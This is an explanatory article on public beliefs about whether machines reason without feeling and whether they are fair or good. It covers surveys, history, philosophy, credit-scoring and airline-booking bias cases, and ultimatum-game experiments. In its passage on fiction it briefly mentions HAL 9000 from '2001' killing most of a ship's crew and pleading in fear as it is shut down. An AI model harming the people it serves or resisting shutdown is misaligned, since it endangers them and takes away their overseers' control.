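# Public beliefs about machine rationality and machine goodness

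## What do people believe about reason and goodness in machines?

Public beliefs about machine rationality and goodness are what people without technical training think about how computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions, and whether those decisions will be fair, right or kind. Psychologists and researchers in communication and human-computer interaction study these beliefs with surveys and experiments. Many people assume that machines reason without feeling. Some conclude that machines will therefore be impartial or even moral, others that they will be cold, and many think both. These beliefs matter in practice because few people can inspect the software that ranks their job application or prices their insurance, so they rely on a general idea of what machines are like.

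AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit in July 2015, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him with the help of an automated score. If a bank clerk had refused him instead, he could have wondered whether the clerk disliked his accent, was tired or was keeping the money for a friend. He could also have argued his case and perhaps changed the clerk's mind. When applicants are told that software decided and that "it only follows logic", those who fear prejudice take this to mean that nobody held anything against them, while those who want to explain their circumstances conclude that nobody will listen.

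People voice both reactions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. One participant went along with a computer that had "used the same sort of reasoning that I did". Another objected to "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". A third called an outcome "a cold decision" and not fair at all, but also found it understandable from the business's point of view. European consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 give some help to applicants who want a person to listen. Anyone whose creditworthiness a lender assesses by automated processing can ask for a human to step in, as the European Commission's *Consumer Protection in Financial Services* explains.

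### Folk theories

A folk theory is a layperson's explanation of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. The belief that a machine "only follows logic" is a folk theory. People who hold it think that logic alone produces the machine's output, and they can predict from this that pleading with the machine or bribing it won't work.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls them "intuitive theories" and describes them as informal, usually incomplete, nearly always about causes, and nearly always distorted in some way. Many people, for example, think a moving object contains a force that gradually runs out. Newton's physics has no such force, but the idea is good enough for catching a ball. Formal training does not erase these ideas. Even professional astronomers take longer to verify statements that clash with an earth-centred picture of the sky.

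A person can also hold contradictory folk theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of people who believe that each species has a fixed essence and also believe in natural selection, which cannot work unless members of a species differ. They may never compare the two ideas, or they may notice the conflict and keep both because each is useful in some situations. So it is not odd for a person to trust software to be fair in hiring but call it heartless in medicine.

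The beliefs that researchers report may not amount to theories, because a theory needs parts that fit together. Someone who has never thought about credit scoring can tick "agree" on a survey without having a theory behind the answer.

### Four claims and the gaps between them

The hopeful argument is that machines reason without feeling, so they favour nobody, and so they will do what is right. The fearful argument starts from the same belief but concludes that machines will not care about anyone. Together, the two arguments contain four separate claims, and none of the inferences between them is reliable.

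The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a source supposedly machine-like traits, such as accuracy and objectivity, because it is a machine. Researchers can use a scale to measure how strongly people hold this belief. A machine without feelings can still favour someone if its owner gains from how it sorts the options. This happened with SABRE, an airline booking system from the 1960s. American Airlines built it with IBM, and travel agents across the United States came to use it to book flights on most airlines. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms* that employees at American noticed agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the company chose sorting criteria that suited its own flights. Agents and competitors began to see American flights at the top that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's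 president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for having created the system.

The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses, helps to identify what went wrong. Gert defines an agent as impartial in a certain respect, and toward a certain group, if and only if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or are harmed. Asking whether a machine is impartial therefore requires specifying in what respect and toward which group. SABRE could treat every traveller alike and still favour some airlines over others.

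A machine that "only follows logic" can apply the same rules to everyone and still treat people unfairly, as the Finnish loan case shows. The scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in various groups, based on population data. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also counted. The applicant had no record of missed payments, and Svea Ekonomi did not look into his income. Had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker, he would have got the loan. The system used the same table for every applicant, without a clerk's moods or friendships affecting the result, and was consistently unfair to the same people. In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The lender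 had defended its method on economic grounds, according to a statement by the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman that Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, published. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to give a complainant information about the logic of its automated decisions.

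A defender of the hopeful view can fairly reply that a table with a column for sex was never impartial, but a procedure can be impartial in every respect and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised a family heirloom to one of two sons and then flips a coin to decide who gets it. The coin favours neither son, but deciding this way disregards the promise. The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes between whether someone applies a rule impartially and whether the rule itself could stand up to an impartial assessment. Automation can help people apply a rule evenly, but they still have to choose a good rule.

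The remaining step in the fearful view is that a machine without feelings cannot care. This is true by definition if caring is a feeling. But much of what people want from a caring official is for their circumstances to be taken into account, and software can do some of that. In one of the fictional refusals that Binns and colleagues used, the applicant for a 5,000-pound loan learned from the message that another 2,000 pounds of income, or a request for a smaller sum, would have changed the outcome. One participant approved, saying "reject him, but give him alternatives". The program doesn't need to feel sorry for the applicant to offer this help, and a clerk's sympathy wouldn't guarantee it.

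Philosophers debated a version of this question long before automated lending. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed to understand moral judgments through an "ideal observer" who knows all the relevant facts, has no particular interests and is incapable of emotion. Critics answered that such an observer would be indifferent, and that there was no reason to trust the moral judgment of someone whom nothing moved. Defenders can add compassion and wisdom to the definition, but then "ideal observer" may just mean a person who judges correctly. The alarmed loan applicant can therefore make a serious argument that perhaps nobody can see what is right without being moved by it. If so, a machine without feelings will fail at doing right as well as at caring, and the hopeful view is wrong. But this is a substantive claim about what good judgment requires, and a machine's lack of feelings does not prove it.

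### Two senses of "rational" and four of "good"

People slide between the four claims largely because two words are ambiguous. "Rational" can mean free of emotion, or it can mean instrumentally rational, that is, skilled at choosing actions that achieve one's goals, whatever the goals are. People confuse the two meanings, probably because anger and panic spoil so many plans. But fear serves a person's goals well when it sends them out of a burning house. Svea Ekonomi's points table involved no emotion, but it counted place of residence, and the tribunal held that nobody can infer a person's ability to repay from that, even with statistics. SABRE's display rules were rational in the goal-achieving sense, since by Crandall's own account they raised his company's market share.

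In some of the questionnaires for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent is working towards. This definition leaves the goals open, as does the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

"Good" is even more ambiguous, with at least four senses. Impartiality means deciding by the same standard for everyone, without favouring oneself or one's group. Moral competence is the ability to know moral norms, foresee good and bad outcomes and justify a judgment. Moral motivation means caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Caring, in a narrower sense, means feeling concern for a particular person. People often have one of these without another. Myers and Everett give the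 example of a psychopath who understands moral norms quite well but feels no pull to follow them, and so has competence without motivation. A well-meaning bungler has motivation without competence. A loan officer who bends the rules for a weeping neighbour cares but is not impartial, while a colleague may want to treat every applicant justly and feel nothing for any of them.

Myers and Everett ask about competence and motivation separately. For competence, they ask how much an agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict good and bad outcomes, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they ask about its concern to avoid harm, its motivation to help others, and its fairness. Answers about fairness are hard to interpret because the question's wording includes being "unbiased and impartial". A participant who thinks a machine is impartial because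 it has no feelings may rate it highly on fairness, raising its score for moral motivation, without believing that it is motivated by anything. Some people refuse to judge machines at all. One participant told Binns and colleagues that "you can't really make a judgement about a computer" because it just does what someone tells it to do.

### Concepts and measures from psychology

Psychologists have found it useful to describe our impressions of other people along two main dimensions. Warmth covers good intentions, kindness and honesty, while competence covers skill and intelligence. We use the first to judge whether someone wishes us harm and the second to judge whether they could carry it out. (Some researchers split warmth into morality, which includes honesty, and friendliness.) Beliefs about machine reason mostly concern competence, and beliefs about machine goodness mostly concern warmth.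 Each can influence the other through the halo effect, in which a good impression on one trait raises the ratings of others.

People perceive minds along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. These differ from warmth and competence, which describe what someone is like rather than how much of a mind they have. A cruel man is low in warmth, for example, but nobody doubts that he can feel pain. Someone who calls a credit-scoring program cold may mean that it is unkind or that it has no mind with which to feel anything, and a survey that offers only the word "cold" cannot distinguish the two.

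Three more terms concern people's reliance on machines rather than their impressions of them. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to an equal or better algorithm's. Algorithm appreciation is giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. One person can show both, for example by relying heavily on a program's estimate of default risk while insisting that a human make the final decision. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output, by following wrong advice or missing what the machine failed to flag. A clerk who lets an obvious error through because the score looked fine shows automation bias. Algorithm appreciation isn't necessarily a mistake, since a clerk may be right to prefer a good scoring program to a colleague's hunch.

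Much of the evidence on these beliefs comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge short invented cases that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or an AI made a decision. Myers and Everett, for instance, describe either a man named Tom or a system named OmegaAI in nearly the same words, and ask how moral, trustworthy and dangerous participants expect him or it to be. If participants are assigned to versions at random, the differing detail can explain a difference in average answers. But swapping "Tom" for "OmegaAI" may change more than one detail, since readers may picture a company behind the AI and nobody behind Tom. Showing each person both versions makes comparison easier but also hints at what the researcher is testing. Binns and colleagues also concede that their invented scenarios may be less realistic than surveys of people who have experienced such decisions.

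Many of these studies report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If people who read about software rate a refusal at 4.6 for fairness on a seven-point scale, people who read about a clerk rate it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal when d is 0.5. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher group gives the higher rating about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if there were no difference. When the same people answer twice, as in some of the studies by Myers and Everett, the divisor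 can instead be the spread of individual changes. The same shift in the average then gives a different d, so it is unwise to compare figures across designs. Even a trivial difference will pass a significance test in a large enough sample, so statistical significance does not imply a large d.

Researchers often use mediation analysis to study why a difference arises. Suppose people trust a bank's refusal more when they read that software made it, and a researcher suspects this is because they believe software is impartial. The researcher estimates how much the word "software" raises ratings of impartiality (say 0.6 points) and how much trust rises with each point of impartiality among people who read the same version (say 0.5 points). Multiplying the two gives an "indirect effect" of 0.3 points of trust. But the 0.5 may not show how much impartiality affects trust, because the researcher randomly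 assigned which version people read, not how impartial they believed the software was. People who like technology may rate both impartiality and trust highly, and others may trust the software first and then call it impartial to make sense of their trust. The calculation would give 0.3 in either case. A better test would randomly change the belief itself, for instance by telling half of the participants that an audit found the software even-handed, though the result could still be misleading if news of the audit also made the bank seem more honest.

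## Where did the picture of the logical machine come from?

The idea that calculation could settle disputes fairly is more than two and a half centuries older than the electronic computer. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a German philosopher who had trained as a lawyer, wanted to write every concept as a number, so that people could check an argument the way they check a sum. In drafts from 1679 he tried this with small whole numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which he defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. The statement that all humans are animals is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Leibniz imagined that two people who disagreed would one day say "Let us calculate" and settle the dispute that way.

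Leibniz never finished the scheme, but in such a dispute neither side's rank or eloquence would have counted. However, someone has to choose the numbers before the arithmetic can start, and the biased judgment he wanted to remove can return at that point, as it did with the Finnish lender's points table.

### Rules in place of judgment

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and engineers came to prefer fixed numerical rules to their own expertise mostly when outsiders distrusted them, rather than out of envy for the success of physics. In 1853 British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgment about whether an insurance company was sound, and they had enough standing for that answer to be accepted. The US Army Corps of Engineers was more vulnerable to challenge. After Congress required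 in 1936 that the benefits of flood-control projects exceed their costs, railways, power companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, and its engineers responded with increasingly detailed rules for counting. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter writes. If he is right, numbers appeal to officials partly because they protect against charges of favouritism, which even an incorrect number can do.

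Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison tell a related story about scientists in *Objectivity* (2007), a history of the pictures in scientific atlases. Eighteenth-century naturalists drew an ideal specimen, leaving out the flaws of any actual plant or skeleton. From the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists came to see this tidying up as a temptation to resist. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical shapes. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he found that they were lopsided and that he had been correcting them without noticing. Daston and Galison call the new ideal "mechanical objectivity". Its followers admired machines such as the camera because machines don't tire or favour a theory. They accepted blurred and cluttered images to avoid interfering, even when this made the images less accurate. In the twentieth century,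 many scientists returned to trained judgment because someone still had to interpret images such as X-rays.

Both books are about professionals, who left papers behind. What everyone else thought is harder to recover until pollsters began asking about computers.

### Brains, tools and the first polls

Journalists introducing computers to the public around 1950 often called them mechanical brains. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) reports that the name infuriated many of the people who built the machines. Howard Aiken of Harvard's Computation Laboratory insisted that computers "can't think any more than a stone" and were just timesaving tools, but Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a startling similarity to the human brain. Cartoonists drew an executive becoming tearful over a button that did the job he had started in. In research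 that Penn State describes, Yood suggests that the brain metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious, and that manufacturers had to run a publicity campaign to calm them.

In 1963 Robert S. Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, surveyed about 3,000 American adults and found two descriptions of computers in their answers. He published the results in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. People said whether they agreed with a series of statements, and *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) includes 17 of them. Some describe useful machines that "are extremely accurate and exact", "make it possible to speed up scientific progress" and "will help bring about a better way of life for the average man". Others describe something stranger, machines that "can think like a human being thinks", have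 "no limit" to what they can do, and someday "may be running our lives for us".

Lee used factor analysis, a technique that groups together statements which the same people tend to accept or reject. The answers formed two groups, which he called the "beneficial tool" and the "awesome thinking machine" perspectives. The two were independent, so a person's score on one barely predicted their score on the other. If a pollster had asked only whether people were for or against computers, someone who found the machines both useful and frightening would have landed in the middle, alongside someone who had no strong feelings about them.

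The finding that the two factors are independent is weaker than it sounds, because researchers at the time usually used a form of factor analysis that forces factors to be uncorrelated. The firmer result is that the statements formed two groups rather than a single scale from friendly to hostile. The wording may have contributed to this split. One statement reads "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening", which introduced the brain metaphor before respondents gave their reaction.

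None of the 17 statements mentions fairness or emotion. The closest to saying that machines are impartial is that they "can make important decisions better than people", and the closest to saying that they are cold is that "the individual person will not count for much anymore". So Lee's survey is good evidence that Americans in 1963 had ideas about how accurate computers were and whether they could think, but it can't show whether they expected a computer to treat them fairly.

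A Canadian government survey of 1,030 people in June 1971 found a view close to the picture of the logical machine. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) reports that 35 per cent agreed that computers can make some important decisions better than people, but only 14 per cent agreed that computers can think the way humans do. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, at least 21 per cent of the sample must have believed that a computer could decide better than a person without thinking like one. Sixty-two per cent said computers make you feel that people are just becoming numbers, and 70 per cent expected computers to cause unemployment, or serious errors because they take no account of human factors.

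Only 13 per cent of these people reported direct contact with a computer, however they understood the phrase, although 72 per cent had received something at home that a computer had printed. The researchers concluded that people were responding to a symbol of technological change and knew little about the machine itself. Most held "two sets of conflicting attitudes", accepting the benefits to society intellectually but fearing what computers would do to their own lives and relationships. In discussion groups held in Toronto and Montreal before the main survey, some French speakers called the computer a *machine idéale*, and women in Montreal especially found it impersonal.

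The Canadian researchers also ran a factor analysis and found seven factors, whereas Lee had found two. Fear of depersonalisation and loss of control accounted for 17.4 per cent of the variation in answers, belief in technological benefits for 9.7 per cent, and the idea of the computer as a "supermachine" for 4.5 per cent. The psychologist Grant Noble recounts a 1983 Australian replication in which Morrison gave Lee's questions to students at the University of New England. There too, a negative factor explained the largest share of the variation, covering fears about lost jobs, dehumanisation, unreliability and power over people's lives. These results do not establish that the public had become more negative about computers since Lee's study. Australian students are not a cross-section of American adults, and a factor's share of the variation depends partly on how many statements about it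 the researchers included. That share also measures how much people disagree with one another, not how worried they are on average.

In 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, and *Time* magazine surveyed about 1,000 adults in the United States by telephone. An abstract titled *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) probably describes the same poll, and its title gives the main result. According to Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 54 per cent of the adults in the AFIPS and *Time* poll agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 per cent disagreed. When *Creative Computing* put the statement to 300 adults four years later, 37 per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed. The 17-point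 fall is too large to be due to chance in samples of that size, but *Creative Computing* was a magazine for computer enthusiasts, and the people it reached may already have liked computers more.

The same questionnaire shows how the belief in accurate machines could pass as fact. Among the adults, 67 per cent agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes but computers are "for the most part, error free", as did 72 per cent of the 543 young people whom Creative Computing also surveyed. The magazine marked this as the correct answer and worried about those who got it wrong. It was correct in the narrow sense that the hardware seldom made arithmetic errors, but correct arithmetic doesn't help someone who receives a wrong bill. A 1969 congressional report, which the National Library of Medicine displays online, warned against this confusion, in which laypeople took the programmers' saying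 "garbage in, garbage out" to mean "garbage in, gospel out".

A 1973 federal report on computerised records, available from HHS, the US health department, gives the example of a national register that states could use to check whether applicants for a driving licence had previously had one withdrawn. After staff screened the computer's matches by hand, about 500 probable matches remained each day, and about a quarter of these were wrong. So around 125 people a day might have to prove that their licence had not been withdrawn. The match was only supposed to alert officials to a possible record, but at least one state left the whole burden of proof to the applicant. Officials there may have trusted the computer, or just found it cheaper to make the applicant do the work.

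### Weizenbaum's objection

*Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of the decade's ideas about technology, argues that as machines took over calculation, people looking for what was special about humans moved the "heart of humanity" from intelligence to emotion. Wiener's theory of control, cybernetics, explained a person reaching for a glass and a torpedo following a ship in the same way, as movement corrected by feedback. People also faced the threat of losing their jobs to automation and their lives to the hydrogen bomb. If this argument is right, the picture of the unfeeling machine comes partly from how people came to describe themselves.

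In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum turned this contrast into an argument about what computers should be allowed to do. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, had written ELIZA in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's typed remarks back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He distinguished deciding, a computation that can in principle be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgment. He granted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but held that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

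Joseph Weizenbaum's wider target was what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as one about the best means to a given end. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on his book of the same name, highlights his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. The scientists, who needed no computer to reason like one, thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

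John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought the question itself was monstrous. In a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy replied that moralising which is "both vehement and vague" invites authoritarian abuse, since it gives nobody a clear rule about which research to stop. McCarthy has a point about vagueness. Weizenbaum's case also needs the premise that good judgment depends on compassion, the same premise that divided philosophers over Firth's unfeeling observer. Weizenbaum agreed with the people he attacked that the computer was a calculator without feelings, but disagreed with them about whether to put it in charge.

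Some of the public made a similar distinction. Agnir describes a study in which Kenneth Kerber asked about particular uses of computers instead of computers in general. Respondents liked the quantitative uses, somewhat favoured using computers to keep files on people, and moderately opposed letting computers make decisions about people.

### Unfeeling machines in fiction and the news

Writers had been drawing both conclusions from the unfeeling machine for decades. In Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence" (1946), a politician's opponents accuse him of being a robot, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin remarks that a robot would make the best civil executive because it would be incapable of corruption or prejudice. But Asimov's robots are good mainly because of their built-in laws against harming people, rather than their lack of feeling. Other authors mocked the hope. *Fictional Computers and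 Their Themes*, a review of early stories about computers, describes "Graveyard of Dreams", in which the people of a distant planet search for a great computer they believe an army left behind in a war. A young man who has studied computers on Earth realises that they want "a machine god that they can bring all their troubles to". According to the review, such stories are less about fear of machines than about people remaining responsible for their decisions.

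HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987 to 1994), are the usual examples of the logical machine. HAL kills most of the crew and speaks in a calm, courteous voice. Data has no emotions for most of the series and is among the most honest and loyal people on the ship. The two characters therefore give opposite pictures of how an unemotional machine behaves. HAL is also a poor example of a machine without feelings, since it says it is afraid while an astronaut shuts it down, though viewers seem to remember its calm voice better than this plea.

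Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) gives a broader picture than a few famous characters can. It draws on some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly from the English-speaking West in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and sorts their themes into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, including for company, but fear that people will stop needing one another. They hope AI will give them power over enemies, but fear that it will turn on them. Each fear grows out of getting what one hoped for, which helps explain why the same person can be both hopeful and afraid. However, the four hopes concern what AI might do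 to human life, and none is the hope for an impartial judge.

For *"Scary Robots": Examining Public Responses to AI* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal then asked a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain whether they had come across each of these eight storylines and how it made them feel. The storylines about automation were the best known, followed by the one in which AI becomes more powerful than humans. Only the storylines about an easier life and a longer life aroused more excitement than concern. Asked to explain what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent said it meant robots. Recognising a storyline doesn't show where someone came across it, and people may call an idea familiar because it is easy to understand.

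News coverage has been more optimistic than these answers. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz searched *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for mentions of AI and robots. They paid online workers to code more than 8,000 paragraphs, with several workers recording whether each paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes or worries it contained, such as better health care, better decisions, lost jobs or loss of control. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009. Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage throughout, but worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about work grew in the later years. The workers could record a claim that AI lacked ethical reasoning or improved decisions, but they did not record whether an article presented machines as unemotional or unbiased, so praise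 for an accurate medical program and praise for a lovable robot dog could both count as optimistic.

In *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen give one reason for the cheerful tone. They examined 760 articles published by six British news outlets over eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources in the articles came from industry. Readers of such coverage often learn about AI from people selling AI products, much as readers in the 1950s learned about computers from the companies that made them, which were trying to reassure the public. The study covers the period before chatbots became common, so its proportions may no longer hold.

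### Do films and news cause the beliefs?

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) suggests that long exposure to unemotional machines in fiction may have taught people to see AI as rational. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, who wrote the paper, name HAL, Data and the machines of *The Matrix* in a summary for policymakers, *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* Their experiments measured the belief and its effects but did not test where it came from. They also mention engineering as a possible source, since a standard textbook definition treats an AI agent as rational, selecting the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance.

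Americans already had much of this picture when Lee ran his survey, five years before HAL appeared and 24 years before Data. Those characters therefore can't be its original source, though they may have sustained it or made it more vivid. Public beliefs can also shape fiction, since screenwriters need characters the audience will understand at once. Data's wish to feel, for example, makes sense only to viewers who already expect machines to feel nothing.

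In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, a survey experiment with Americans, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) looked for an effect of films on opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI opposed such weapons more strongly, and the link was stronger among the politically active. This is consistent with films shaping opinion but doesn't establish it, because the number of films people had seen wasn't randomly assigned. People who watch many of these films may differ in age, sex or politics from those who don't, and people who already find armed robots alarming may choose or remember such films more. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Opposition to autonomous weapons also doesn't show whether people think machines are logical, since someone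 could oppose them while believing them either perfectly logical or hopelessly unreliable.

Another survey found a link in the opposite direction. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, S. Shyam Sundar, T. Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung (2016) asked 379 older adults to recall robots they had seen in the media. Those who recalled more of them were less anxious about robots. Familiarity may be calming, or people who like robots may remember more of them. The surveys measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to believe that robots on screen simply frighten people.

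Random assignment can separate these explanations, at least for brief exposures. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), in *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots*, had just over 70 people interact with a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story about it, some a factual leaflet, and others nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. So fiction can change how people see a machine, even in one sitting. The effect was on eeriness, though, and the experiment did not show whether it lasted. To test the picture of the logical machine more directly, researchers could randomly give people stories in which a computer is either cool and detached or moody and partial, then ask them weeks later how fairly they would expect a loan program to treat them.

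The main rival explanation is people's experience with computers. The 1973 report from HHS traces the "dehumanizing" image of computers partly to the way organisations used them. A clerk could write a note in the margin of a paper file, but a computer record usually had no room for anything its designers had not planned for, so people had to fit into a few fixed categories. Customers received wrong bills and unjustified demands for payment, and their resentment spread to other uses of computers. In the Paris area, changes to family benefit rates disrupted a computer system serving 700,000 families so badly that staff had to clear the emergency payments by hand. People who had dealt with a system like that could have concluded that computers were rigid and unresponsive without seeing a film. Bad experiences can't be the whole explanation either, because in a 1971 survey of Canadians by the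 Social Survey Research Centre, 64 per cent had never come across a computer error, and nearly as many said that computers made people feel like numbers.

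## Do people see machines as reasoning rather than feeling?

The early pollsters asked whether computers were accurate, useful or frightening, but not whether they decide by reason or by feeling. Researchers at University College Dublin asked this directly in experiments they published in March 2026 as *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*. They recruited 100 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half rated what "a typical person" bases decisions on, and the rest did the same for "a typical AI", using a nine-point scale from 1 for feeling to 9 for reason.

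On a scale with a midpoint of 5, where higher ratings were closer to "reason", the AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. Participants therefore saw AI as almost pure reason and people as a mixture that leans slightly towards feeling. The figures the paper labels as Cohen's d match the standard deviations of the ratings, so they don't show how large the difference is. The averages and standard deviations give a d of about 3.3, roughly four times the conventional threshold for a large effect. If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be closer to "reason" than a randomly chosen rating of the person about 99 per cent of the time.

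On a single scale from feeling to reason, people can't say that a decision-maker uses both, or neither. So in a second study, 101 people rated reason and feeling separately for a typical AI and a typical person. On average, they rated the AI 5.78 points higher on reason than on feeling. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, so the AI must have averaged at least 6.78 for reason and at most 3.22 for feeling. They rated the person 1.68 points higher on feeling than on reason. Because the two gaps run in opposite directions, they differ by 7.46 points, which gives a d of 2.2 when divided by the spread of individual differences, or about 3.3 when divided by the spread of the scores.

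These questions are about what decisions are based on, not how good they are, and someone can think that a machine relies on reason but reasons badly. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in late May and early June 2026 to compare AI's thinking and reasoning with humans', 43 per cent said AI's was worse, 21 per cent about the same and 17 per cent better.

### Ten cents from a machine

The Dublin researchers then looked for an effect on behaviour, using the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise, both get nothing. A one-shot game has a single round, so the responder can't gain by rejecting a low offer to get better ones later. Game theorists predict the outcome by working backwards from the responder's choice. A responder who wants only money will accept any amount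 above zero, so a proposer who knows this will offer as little as possible. In practice, responders often give up money to reject a lopsided split.

Each participant was told that the other player was either another participant or a recently developed AI. In fact, everyone was a responder and got the same offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. Among the 626 people analysed, 49.2 per cent of those who thought the offer came from an AI accepted it, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who thought it came from a human. This gap of 11.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 19 points.

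The researchers' explanation is that people reason more when they face a reasoning opponent. After deciding, participants rated how much the proposer had relied on reason and on feeling. They again saw the AI as more driven by reason than the human, but the gap had shrunk to 2.75 points (d = 0.63). Participants also disagreed with one another much more than in the second study. People seem less certain that AI relies only on reason when they judge a particular opponent that has just made them a stingy offer, although the change in the question's wording could also explain the difference.

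A mediation analysis fitted the researchers' explanation, but people answered the questions about the proposer after choosing whether to accept the money, so accepting it may have led them to call the proposer rational. The researchers concede this and suggest measuring beliefs about the proposer's rationality a few days before the game.

The paper also acknowledges a rival explanation for this result. Many responders reject 10 cents to punish someone for being greedy. If they see no hostile intent in a machine, its low offer isn't an insult and there is nobody to punish, so they could accept the money without having become any more rational. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on how people and machines interact, gives this explanation some support. It reports that people see machines as less capable of intentions than humans, and as lacking self-interest.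 Half of the responders still turned the AI down, perhaps because they dislike unequal outcomes whoever causes them.

The paper proposes a test in which the proposer is a human whom the researchers describe as highly intelligent or as lacking emotional ability. If people respond rationally to a proposer they see as rational, they should accept this person's offers more often than an ordinary person's. If they are reacting to intent, they shouldn't, because someone who calmly works out how to keep 90 cents is still greedy. The two explanations also differ in games that reward cooperation. People who expect a machine to maximise its own winnings should expect it to betray them, while people who think it has no self-interest have less reason to expect this.

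Under either explanation, rejecting the offer can also be rational. Accepting is instrumentally rational for someone who only wants money, but someone who would gladly pay 10 cents to stop an unfair split achieves that goal by rejecting it.

### Measuring the machine heuristic

The machine heuristic covers more than reason, and researchers have often measured it with a few improvised questions. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, asked whether machines are more objective than humans, whether they make better decisions about ethics, and whether their decisions don't harm others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, was only 0.56, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. For three questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.3. Believing that machines are objective therefore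 went only loosely with believing that they are ethical or harmless, which suggests that these beliefs shouldn't be treated as one.

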